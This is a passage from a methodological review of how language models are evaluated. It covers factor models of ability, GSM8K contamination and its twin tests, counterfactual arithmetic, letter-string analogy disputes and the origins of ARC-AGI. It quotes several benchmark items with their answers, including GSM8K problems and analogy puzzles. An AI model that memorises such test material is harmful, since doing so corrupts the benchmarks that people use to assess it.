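In the first equation, a model's ability $f_k$ depends on its number of parameters, $n$, and on other things, $u_k$, that make it better or worse than expected for its size. In the second, its adjusted score on task $t$ depends on the abilities, weighted by the loadings $L_{tk}$, and on an error specific to the task. Ordinary factor analysis has only the second equation, so size can look like an ability in its results.

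Researchers can then check whether tasks that should need the same ability load on the same factor, and whether other tasks load on different ones. Three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the variation the tasks share. The first was strongest on simple counting and reading information from tables. The second covered sarcasm, judgments about causes and some logical deduction. The third covered problems that require tracking changes over several steps, and was mostly present in the largest models.

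These groups are plausible, but the thesis named them after seeing the results, and it is not obvious why sarcasm and logical deduction should depend on the same ability. The thesis's results also don't support its claim that including size shows the dominant general factor to be an illusion. When it used the adjusted scores without the equation for size, it got nearly the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The adjustment to the scores had already split up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. So whether the data seem to contain one large ability or three depends partly on the scale used for the scores.

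Finally, the thesis left out one task at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those abilities relate to the missing task. It then predicted the top 20%'s scores on that task. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method based on principal components and 3.56 for predictions from model size alone.

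The advantage over the earlier method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one task, working out when someone was free. But both methods did much better than model size alone, which is evidence that something besides the number of parameters connects scores on different tasks. That could be a shared ability or similar training.

All 19 tasks were multiple choice, so the method could show which tasks' scores rise together, but not whether the same abilities would appear with written answers. Campbell and Fiske's check requires that kind of comparison between formats.

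### Measuring breadth instead

If a hidden ability is so hard to identify, researchers could stop looking for one and measure only generality, the average score, as Dhar and colleagues recommend. Like Thomson, they argue that overlapping demands can make scores rise together without any general intelligence. They also note that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, are not always preferred on LMArena, a website where users vote between answers. Preferences depend on style as well as ability, so this is weaker evidence against intelligence tests than it first appears.

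Anyone can check an average without settling what intelligence is. But its meaning depends on which tasks are included and how much each one counts, and Dhar and colleagues don't specify either. A model could average 90% on school examinations and 40% on a typical week of office work, and each figure would be its generality for that set of tasks.

They also give a second definition that conflicts with the first. It defines generality as $1/S$, where $S$ measures how widely a model's successes spread around their average difficulty. To calculate $S$, they multiply the success rate at each difficulty by the squared distance from that average, add up the results over all difficulties and take the square root.

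The measure is meant to rate a system as general if it succeeds reliably up to some difficulty and then fails, rather than succeeding on scattered tasks. For a model that solves everything up to difficulty $d$ and nothing harder, the definition gives a generality of $\sqrt{12/d^3}$. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 therefore scores about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 scores about 0.11. The measure rates the first model as far more general, although the second has a higher average score on any set of tasks that includes some with difficulty between 1 and 10.

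Dhar and colleagues further argue that testing a model on $n$ tasks instead of one reduces the error in its estimated average by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. The proof assumes that the tasks are independent random draws from everything the model might face. Benchmark developers don't choose tasks that way, and often choose similar ones. If the errors from 100 tasks have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average is only about as precise as one from two independent tasks.

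The proof also drops an important error term, one that depends only on the number of tasks. The final formula therefore wrongly implies that asking more questions on each task would remove this error too. Asking a million questions on each of ten tasks would measure the model's performance on those ten very precisely, but leave much of the uncertainty about how it would do on an eleventh.

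## School arithmetic problems: when a test has leaked into training

Benchmark scores are misleading if models have already seen the questions. Researchers have studied this most closely with GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, usually in several steps. In one, the solver has to work out how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624.

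Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) reported in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that even the largest language models of the time did poorly on these problems. Scores then rose very quickly, and by April 2024 a paper reported its score in its title, *Achieving >97% on GSM8K* (2024).

Scores this high barely distinguish strong models from one another. Current models make so few mistakes on such problems that people can use the mistakes to find faulty questions. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 solve 20 versions of each problem in their own test, and reviewed by hand the problems it got wrong. One faulty question asked how much more likely one dice result was than another, without making clear whether the answer should be a ratio or a difference in percentage points.

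OpenAI published the 1,319 test problems along with the 7,473 meant for training, so anyone who collects web text for pretraining is likely to collect the test too.

### Leaked items, leaked variants and dense practice

A model might have seen the problem about James word for word, in which case it could recall 624. It might instead have seen a variant, such as this invented one: "Every Monday and Thursday, Aisha posts a four-page letter to each of her three cousins. How many pages does she write in a year?" The answer is different, but the same steps solve both problems. Or the model might have practised on thousands of arithmetic stories, none especially close to the one about James.

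Dense practice of this kind can raise scores a lot. *TinyGSM* (2023) used GPT-3.5 to generate problems in the style of GSM8K, with solutions written as short programs. Training on them raised a small 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 44.6% to 68.2%, and adding a second model to choose among its answers raised it to 81.5%.

Suppose a model relies entirely on what it saw in training. The table shows how two kinds of new test would affect its score.

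| In the training data | Same problems, new names and numbers | Freshly written problems |
|---|---|---|
| The test problems themselves | Falls | Falls |
| Variants with the same steps | Holds up | Falls |
| Thousands of similar problems | Holds up | Holds up |

Practice on many similar problems makes a test familiar, though it would be odd to call this cheating, since schoolchildren prepare for exams in the same way.

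### Ways to look for contamination

The simplest method is to search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. Developers often delete the matches. The search catches exact copies but misses Aisha's letters, which share no long phrase with James's, and it would also miss a translation of the original. Outsiders usually can't run the search because they don't have the training data.

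A paraphrase search converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for training texts whose numbers are close to those of a test problem. It could well find Aisha's letters but would probably miss a story about a machine that makes 3 parts for each of 2 customers twice a week, even though the steps are the same. A looser definition of "close" would catch that story, but it would also flag many ordinary arithmetic problems.

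Completion tests can detect leaks without access to the training data. The tester gives the model the first half of a problem and checks whether the model reproduces the rest word for word. If it does, the problem has almost certainly leaked, unless the rest was easy to guess. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that nothing leaked, because a model can learn an answer without being able to recite the question.

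Testers can also use questions written after the developer finished collecting training data, such as this year's exam. Those exact questions cannot have leaked, but examiners reuse ideas from earlier years. Testers also have to know when all training ended, including any later fine-tuning.

The last method is to write a new test that matches the old one as closely as possible and compare the scores. A lower score on the new test suggests that the old questions, or close variants, had leaked into training. But a harder new test would also lower the score, and an easier one can hide a leak. Training on many similar problems should raise both scores about equally, so this comparison can't detect it.

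### A newly written twin of GSM8K

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes such a twin, called GSM1k. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones with a set number of steps, without help from language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. The team discarded the problems on which the two answers differed, which left 1,419 of 2,108. After a further quality check, they selected 1,205 so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

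They also checked that the two tests were similar. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models trained before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both tests. The new test therefore seems no harder than the old one, and it may be slightly easier.

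Whether a drop in score exceeds chance depends on the number of problems. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the scores on tests with $n_1$ and $n_2$ problems, and $p$ is the score on all the problems together, the usual calculation is

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}.$$

Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, solved 56.6% of the 1,319 old problems and 50.4% of the 1,205 new ones. It solved 53.6% overall, so the denominator is 0.0199 and $z$ is 0.062/0.0199, or about 3.1. By convention, a gap exceeds chance if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the model were equally good at both kinds of problem, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 0.2% of the time.

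GPT-4o scored 93.1% and 92.9%, which gives a $z$ of only 0.2. The margin of error is about ±2 percentage points, so a real drop of one point could easily go unnoticed. The table gives the published values for several models, which differ slightly from values calculated from rounded scores.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 4.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 3.5 |
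| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 3.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.1% | 55.7% | 1.8 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | 0.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −1.4 |

Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models with the standard prompt. Compared with their scores on the old test, 17 models did worse on the new one by a statistically significant margin, and 2 did better. Chance alone would produce one or two such differences in each direction.

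Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new test, while the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models either reason well enough to solve new problems even if the old test leaked into their training, or come from developers who are more careful about leaks. They favour the first explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have protected only its largest model from leaks.

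A small gap is therefore weak evidence that nothing leaked. Suppose a leak lets a model solve half the problems it would otherwise miss. A model that solves 50% unaided would score 75% on the old test, a gap of 25 points, while one that solves 94% unaided would score 97%, a gap of only 3 points.

To look for memorisation directly, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8K test. For a problem with $c$ characters, made up of words or pieces of words $x_i$, the measure is

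$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

A model that has seen a text in training usually gives it a higher probability. Models that gave the test a higher probability also tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, but the other statistics reported with it fit a correlation of 0.36 better. If that is the correct reading, the probability a model gives the test accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the models' ranking by size of drop.

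The exceptions suggest that exact copies in the training data are only part of the explanation. The score of one model trained with feedback on its steps in mathematics problems dropped by 7.2 points, although the model assigned the test text a fairly low probability. The feedback may have taught it the right steps without showing it the questions. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Even Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, which it could not have done by recalling answers.

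### New names, new numbers and extra clauses

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) altered existing problems instead of writing new ones. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They also made harder versions by adding one or two clauses. For example, a problem about the price of a phone call gained a third price level and then a discount for large bills. In a final version, they added a statement that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer.

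| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The effect of the extra clauses is weak evidence for this, because the clauses make the problems harder for anyone. The clauses also had almost no effect on o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

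Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that most of the drops in score on problems with new names and numbers could be due to chance. The score of a model that solves 79% of problems on average would vary by about 4 points between sets of 100 independent problems, and Gemma's scores varied by only 3. The difference between the original and altered problems was not statistically significant for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the altered problems and one did significantly better.

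With only 100 original problems, though, this test could easily miss a real drop of several points. When Ivanova and colleagues looked at seven models from different families together, they found some evidence of a general decline. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that they would expect almost no variation when only the names change, because someone who truly understands a problem should still solve it.

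The new numbers were also larger. In one template, the original problem had 62 toys, but the new versions had between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the additions in that problem right 82.1% of the time with the new numbers, and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, but it comes from a single template.

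Mirzadeh and colleagues answered that arithmetic slips were rare. In Gemma's written solutions, 98.9% of the calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered problems. But if a problem takes four calculations and any slip makes the answer wrong, the chance of getting all four right is 95.7% on GSM8K and 93.4% on the altered problems. That would account for about 2 of the 8 points that Gemma lost.

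Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Eight models showed a significant change, before any correction for testing so many models. Four of those eight changes were no longer significant after accounting for the size of the numbers in the problems. A drop that is no longer significant may still be real, but the evidence does not support a claim about language models in general. For two models, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than learned patterns.

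### Irrelevant statements

The statistical objections don't explain the last column of the table, where every model did significantly worse. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the total, which is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Showing models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant statement did not generally fix such mistakes.

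The earlier paper *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) reported a similar result. After various irrelevant sentences were added to problems that models had already solved, the models consistently solved no more than 18% of those problems.

There is little evidence for the objection that irrelevant statements also mislead people. *GSM-Plus* (2024) tested three people on GSM8K problems, and they scored 96.8% on the originals and 98.8% on altered versions. But these people had passed a qualifying exam, and the second score combines several kinds of alteration, so it doesn't show how often irrelevant statements mislead ordinary people.

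Another objection is that some of the statements are ambiguous. People usually mention a fact because it matters, so a reader may reasonably try to use it. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested this objection in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems with irrelevant statements, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. Scores on all 945 fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged which statements were truly irrelevant, and only 117 problems remained. Scores on those fell by 0 to 2 points, no more than chance would produce.

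A drop of 30 points on clearly irrelevant statements would have shown up even with 117 problems. But the filter is a weakness. If language models tend to misuse the same statements, GPT-5.5 may have called those statements ambiguous and removed the problems that would expose this tendency. Having people solve the removed problems would help show whether this happened. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) adds another control, neutral statements of the same length containing the same numbers, to separate the effect of distraction from the effect of a longer problem.

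Yang, Huang and colleagues, in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that training models on problems with strong distractions improved their performance, including on problems unlike those in training. A current model's ability to ignore irrelevant details, such as the kiwis' size, could therefore come from better general reasoning or from training on many similar problems.

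### The same problems in fifteen languages

If a model has one skill for arithmetic problems, it should be able to use that skill in any language it can read. Enevoldsen and colleagues translated the 100 templates into other languages, making 15 languages in all, and generated 20 versions of each template. Native speakers checked the translations and adapted details such as currencies. The study tested only models that anyone can download.

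Models did better in languages with more text on the web and worse in languages whose grammar differs more from that of English. By the study's estimate, a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English. Larger models and reasoning models showed a smaller gap between languages with a lot of web text and those with little. The gap linked to grammar was not clearly smaller in larger models, and it was only slightly smaller, if at all, in reasoning models.

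The skill thus carries over in part, but difficulty understanding the question doesn't fully explain the gap. Models fell further behind at each stage, from picking out the right numbers to calculating intermediate results and giving the final answer. Some of the final gap comes from an auxiliary demand, formatting the answer correctly. Models used the required format 94.5% of the time in German but only 77.1% in Marathi, and the scoring program counted any answer it could not find as wrong.

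Success in another language also may not be transfer from English. The training data may have included arithmetic problems in that language, and the study did not train models in one language and test them in another.

Across all models and languages, scores were 3.1 points lower on the new versions than on the original problems. The drop was 1.7 points in English, which could be due to chance, and 5.5 in Russian. Enevoldsen and colleagues point out that models could still memorise the templates, even though each template can generate millions of versions.

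### What a robust score rules out

Suppose a model does equally well on GSM8K and on a newly written test matched to it. To use invented figures, a model that had only memorised answers might do this 5% of the time, one with a well-practised skill for school arithmetic 90%, and a general reasoner 95%. The result would then favour general reasoning over memorised answers by 19 to 1, but over a well-practised skill by less than 1.1 to 1.

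A model's practised skill can also be narrower than a test suggests. Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause. It got slightly better at new problems of that kind but worse at problems with two extra clauses, so a test with only one extra clause would have shown only the improvement. This was a single small model, and o1-preview's 94% on the harder problems shows that models trained differently can do much better.

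Current models are robust to new names, new numbers and clearly irrelevant statements in school arithmetic problems, which is good evidence that they have a flexible skill for solving such problems. These changes stay close to the training data and keep the rules of arithmetic the same, so a practised procedure still gives the right answer. That procedure would give the wrong answer in a counterfactual task, which changes one of the rules.

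## Letter-string analogies: changing the alphabet

In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, the answer is 100. Anyone who understands carrying can work this out, but someone who has only memorised sums will say 89. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, used this idea to build 11 tasks, each with a familiar version and a counterfactual one.

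A model might fail only because it misunderstood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check. For addition, they asked the model which number comes next in the new base. The table shows how GPT-4 did on the check and on adding two-digit numbers step by step.

| GPT-4's accuracy | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the next number | 98% | 90% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
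| Adding, no examples | 60% | 39% | 98% | 57% | 74% |
| Adding, 16 examples in the prompt | 99.9% | 88% | 99.9% | 87% | 89% |

Bases 9 and 11 are closest to base 10, but programmers use bases 8 and 16 much more. Without examples, GPT-4 did better in the bases that are common in text, which suggests that it relied partly on practice with those bases. But 16 examples raised its score in base 9 from 39% to 88%. So few examples could hardly have taught it addition from scratch, so GPT-4 probably already had some general skill at adding in any base. Wu and colleagues likewise concluded that models combine general skills with narrow ones.

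Chess gave a starker result. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether an opening was legal fell from 88% to 54% when the knights and bishops swapped starting squares. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 always passed the check on where those pieces now started.

Wu and colleagues did not test people, who might also find base 9 difficult. The dispute over letter-string analogies is more informative because the researchers gave people and models the same problems.

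### If abc becomes abd

If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become? Most people answer ijl, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The rule "replace the last letter with d" also fits the example and gives ijd, but few people prefer that answer. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised these puzzles in the 1980s to study analogy using problems that require as little outside knowledge as possible.

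In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates. Some puzzles used a different kind of string in the second half, such as iijjkkll or "cold cool warm". GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times the students' odds, so if the students solved half of a set of problems, GPT-3 would solve about 64%. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had developed an ability to solve new analogy problems without training on them.

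The ordinary alphabet appears all over the web, however, so GPT-3 might have relied on familiar sequences. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this by moving 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet to new positions, or by replacing the letters with symbols. They included the new alphabet with each problem and recruited 263 people online for comparison.

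On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 35% for GPT-3.5 and 45% for GPT-4. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did much worse with the new ones, especially the symbols. Yet GPT-4 almost always answered correctly when asked which letter came before or after another in a new alphabet.

The contrast was weaker on harder problems. When the second string also differed in one other way, such as running backwards, people averaged 36% and GPT-3 33%. People also did much worse on these problems when the alphabet consisted of symbols.

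### The counting objection

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that problems with a shuffled alphabet also test counting, which language models were known to do poorly. In their shuffled alphabet, letters 6 to 10 are b f z t n, and letters 21 to 26 are p d i c s e.

If b f z t becomes b f z n, what does p d i c become? The last letter changes to the next one in the changed alphabet, from t in position 9 to n in position 10. The letter c is in position 24 and s is in position 25, so the answer is p d i s.

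GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of such problems. Telling it to think step by step helped, but it still did worse than people. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people, and it usually wrote code to look up the letters' positions without being told to. When Webb and colleagues told this version not to use code, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code.

In an earlier version of that paper, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) broke down the results by problem type. Half the problems used letters that were one place apart or moved one place, and the other half used a distance of two places.

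| Type of problem | Example in the ordinary alphabet | Correct out of 10, one place | Correct out of 10, two places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | abcd → abcde | 10 | 1 |
| Move the last letter forward | abcd → abce | 10 | 9 |
| Move the first letter back | bcde → acde | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | abbcde → abcde | 9 | 9 |
| Fix a wrong letter | abcwe → abcde | 0 | 0 |
| Sort the letters | adcbe → abcde | 3 | 3 |

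The results for extending a sequence by two places support the counting explanation. GPT-4 solved one of the ten problems, the only one where it used code to measure the distance. In the other nine, it wrongly assumed that the distance was one.

Counting explains less about the results in the last two rows, since GPT-4 could look up positions on those problems too. Most of its 20 wrong answers on the "fix" problems followed a different rule that also fitted the example, so the scoring may partly explain these errors.

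Lewis and Mitchell argue that the task doesn't require counting, because a solver who understands what "next" means in the new alphabet doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter. GPT-4 had passed their check for this understanding. But Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly identified the distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time, even though the distances were never more than two.

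These findings are compatible because the two checks differ. "What comes after t?" states the relation to use, while "how far is n from t?" requires the model to work out the relation, as the puzzle does. A model could fail the second check because it miscounted or because it did not see how the letters are related, which is part of reasoning by analogy. In the experiment with code, GPT-4 could usually finish the simpler puzzles once it had the numbers, but this does not settle which of the two caused the failure.

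Code also lets GPT-4 turn an unfamiliar string problem into a familiar kind of number problem. Webb and colleagues reply that people do much the same when they relate a new problem to one they know. That is fair, and GPT-4 found the conversion by itself. Still, the result is better evidence that GPT-4 could translate a problem into familiar terms than that it could reason in unfamiliar terms.

Another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments is harder to explain by difficulty with counting. They used a grid of digits in which the solver has to fill in a blank, normally at the bottom right. When they moved the blank elsewhere, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 had correctly located the blank in all nine positions on a simple grid. A blank at the end may be easier for a program trained to continue text, but that would be a different auxiliary demand from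 counting. Replacing the digits with symbols barely affected GPT-4's score, so unfamiliar symbols do not always impair performance.

### Greek letters, symbols and newer models

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, compared four models with 62 adults and 42 children aged seven to nine. The models, adults and children all worked on five short problems in the Latin alphabet, then the same kinds of problem with Greek letters (near transfer) and with a list of keyboard symbols (far transfer). For instance, if the list includes @ % ! ^ # ~ in that order and @ % becomes @ !, then ^ # becomes ^ ~.

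| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Three of the four models did at least as well as the children with the Latin alphabet, but all four did worse than the children with symbols. The models could still apply rules that only required repeating a symbol, but had more trouble with rules that depended on the order of the list, such as moving back one place.

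The conditions were not quite equal, however. Stevenson and colleagues limited each model's answer to 10 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left no room to work through the list in writing. The models also had some advantages, including an extra worked example and the best of five prompt formats. The experiment shows that these models could not transfer the skill when they had to answer almost immediately, but not how well they would have done with time to work.

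Newer models that can reason before answering do far better on the shuffled alphabet. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave 1,200 problems to each of five models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on its highest reasoning setting, solved 99% of the one-place problems and 97% of the two-place problems. Kimi-K3 scored 91% and 85%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 81% and 76%, Qwen3.8-27B 64% and 63%, and GLM-5.3 59% and 30%. People in the earlier study by Webb and colleagues had averaged 51.5% on the two-place problems.

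GPT-5.4's result is strong evidence that current models can solve these puzzles without relying on the ordinary alphabet. But Long and colleagues used the same shuffled alphabet as Webb and colleagues, which has been public since 2023 and so is no longer a held-out test. When Webb and colleagues repeated their experiment with a second alphabet in 2024, they found almost no difference. Testing GPT-5.4 on a second alphabet would also be worthwhile.

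Among the other models, Qwen3.8-27B scored 3% and Kimi-K3 48% on the two-place problems that involved fixing a wrong letter. Long and colleagues accepted only one answer to each problem, but GPT-4's earlier errors on these problems often followed another valid rule. Someone would have to read the newer models' wrong answers to see whether they also followed a valid rule.

### Testing whether finding letters is the problem

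Researchers who measure an auxiliary demand separately can calculate how much of the failure it explains. Take the problem in which b f z t becomes b f z n. The model has to identify the step from t to n, then find the letter after c. Suppose, with invented figures, that it

- solves 90% of such problems in the ordinary alphabet,
- identifies the distance between two letters in the shuffled alphabet 60% of the time, and
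- finds the letter after a given one 95% of the time.

If these successes are independent, and finding letters is the only new difficulty, the model should solve about

$$0.90 \times 0.60 \times 0.95 \approx 51\%$$

of the problems in the shuffled alphabet. A score near 50% would fit the explanation that it has trouble finding letters. A score of 20% would mean that something else was also going wrong.

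Most of the predicted loss here comes from identifying the distance, which may be part of seeing the analogy. A further test could replace the alphabet with a list of neighbouring pairs ("t, then n", "c, then s" and so on). The model would no longer need to count, but it would still have to recognise the relation and apply it to unfamiliar material. If its score recovered, that would support Webb and colleagues. The tester should also test people with this list, and use the list format with the ordinary alphabet, in case the new format helps or hinders for other reasons.

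Stevenson and colleagues ran a simpler control by asking models for the next and previous letters. Claude 3.5 did well on this task, with about the same accuracy in all three alphabets, yet its score on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%. Trouble finding the next or previous letter therefore doesn't explain its failure to transfer.

Errors can provide evidence too. On the same problem, a model that reverts to the ordinary alphabet will answer p d i d, because d normally follows c. A model that counts one place too far will answer p d i e. A model that interprets the example as "replace the last letter with n" will answer p d i n, which is a defensible rule. All three answers are marked wrong, but only the first suggests dependence on a memorised sequence.

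Lewis and Mitchell examined samples of wrong answers and found that 39% of people's errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. Both models sometimes used the ordinary alphabet by mistake, which very few people did. When GPT-4 could run code, 38% of its errors followed a valid alternative rule, close to the figure for people.

Scoring each letter separately can narrow the problem down further. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that a Gemma model, after two examples of moving the first letter back, always copied the unchanged last letter correctly but got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time. Marking the whole answer wrong would hide that the model had learned part of the pattern.

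### Invented languages

Changing an alphabet leaves most of the task familiar. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* changed more of the task by giving models rules for fictional languages but no examples of correct output. One set of rules required an extra, irrelevant verb with each ordinary one. Another required translation into a language with unusual word order, and some models produced exactly the right translation.

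The story-writing experiment used three types of prompt. The first asked for an ordinary English story. The second also asked for an English story, but listed letter pairs that are rare in English. The third described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The second type is a useful control because, if models merely repeat text from the prompt, the second and third types should produce similar stories.

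In GPT-4o's stories, the listed pairs made up a median of 0% of all letter pairs with the first prompt, 0.2% with the second and 57% with the third. OLMo and a reasoning version of Qwen showed the same pattern. Llama, which was not trained to follow instructions, used slightly more of the pairs when told to write in the new language than when the prompt only listed them, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

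The researchers also searched eight large training collections for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. The models are therefore unlikely to have memorised these languages, though such searches miss paraphrases.

The results count against the view that models only reproduce common sequences of symbols. They are weaker evidence against the explanation that models have many narrow skills, because following written instructions is a heavily practised skill. Using a list of letter pairs is also much easier than applying a whole grammar correctly. The paper claims only that models can form some abstractions, and says that its results do not show general reasoning.

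### Whether people are the right yardstick

Testing people helps show whether a change has made a task harder in itself. In Stevenson and colleagues' experiment, children scored 5 percentage points higher with symbols than with Latin letters, while GPT-4o scored 37 points lower. The symbols were evidently no harder for someone who could apply the same rule to them. Without the children's results, a critic could have attributed GPT-4o's lower score to harder problems.

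But changing the alphabet can add a difficulty that affects only models. A person can look along a printed alphabet, while a model that has to answer in 10 tokens cannot write out its search. If people succeed where a model fails, that therefore doesn't prove the model's reasoning caused the failure. A fair comparison would give both the same instructions and examples, and let both make notes. If the model can run code, people should have a comparable way to look up positions, such as a numbered alphabet.

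Human averages also depend on who takes the test. Lewis and Mitchell's participants did better than Webb and colleagues' undergraduates on the simplest problems in the ordinary alphabet, so a model could score above one group and below the other. Long and colleagues took their human average of 51.5% from 97 people recruited online, who each received $3 and had at most 10 minutes for six problems. Wu and colleagues suspect that people could handle most counterfactual tasks given enough time.

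Human scores are therefore more useful for checking whether a new version is harder than for setting a pass mark. The best measure of transfer is how much a system's own score changes between the familiar version and the new one. Long and colleagues did not report GPT-5.4's score in the ordinary alphabet, but it scored at least 97% in the shuffled one, so changing the alphabet cannot have lowered its score by more than 3 percentage points.

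## The ARC-AGI puzzles and games: testing on tasks nobody has seen

The shuffled alphabet in the letter-string experiments was new to language models only until researchers published it. In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, released a collection of puzzles with two protections against this problem. Every puzzle has its own rule, and testers keep some secret. The collection is now called ARC-AGI-1, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence.

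### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet introduced the puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. He thought that skill at a single task was poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or enough hand-written rules. Leaving out some weights, his measure is the average over tasks of

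$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}.$$

Priors are what the system knows at the start, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much the task differs from what the system learned from. If two people become equally good at a new card game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 1,000, they have the same skill, but the first learned it far more efficiently.

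Nobody can calculate this for a real system, because Chollet measures each quantity by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, and no general method exists for finding those. The puzzles are a practical substitute. If all test-takers start with about the same knowledge and see the same few examples, a higher score should mean more efficient learning. That condition holds fairly well for people, but a language model may have been trained on thousands of similar puzzles.

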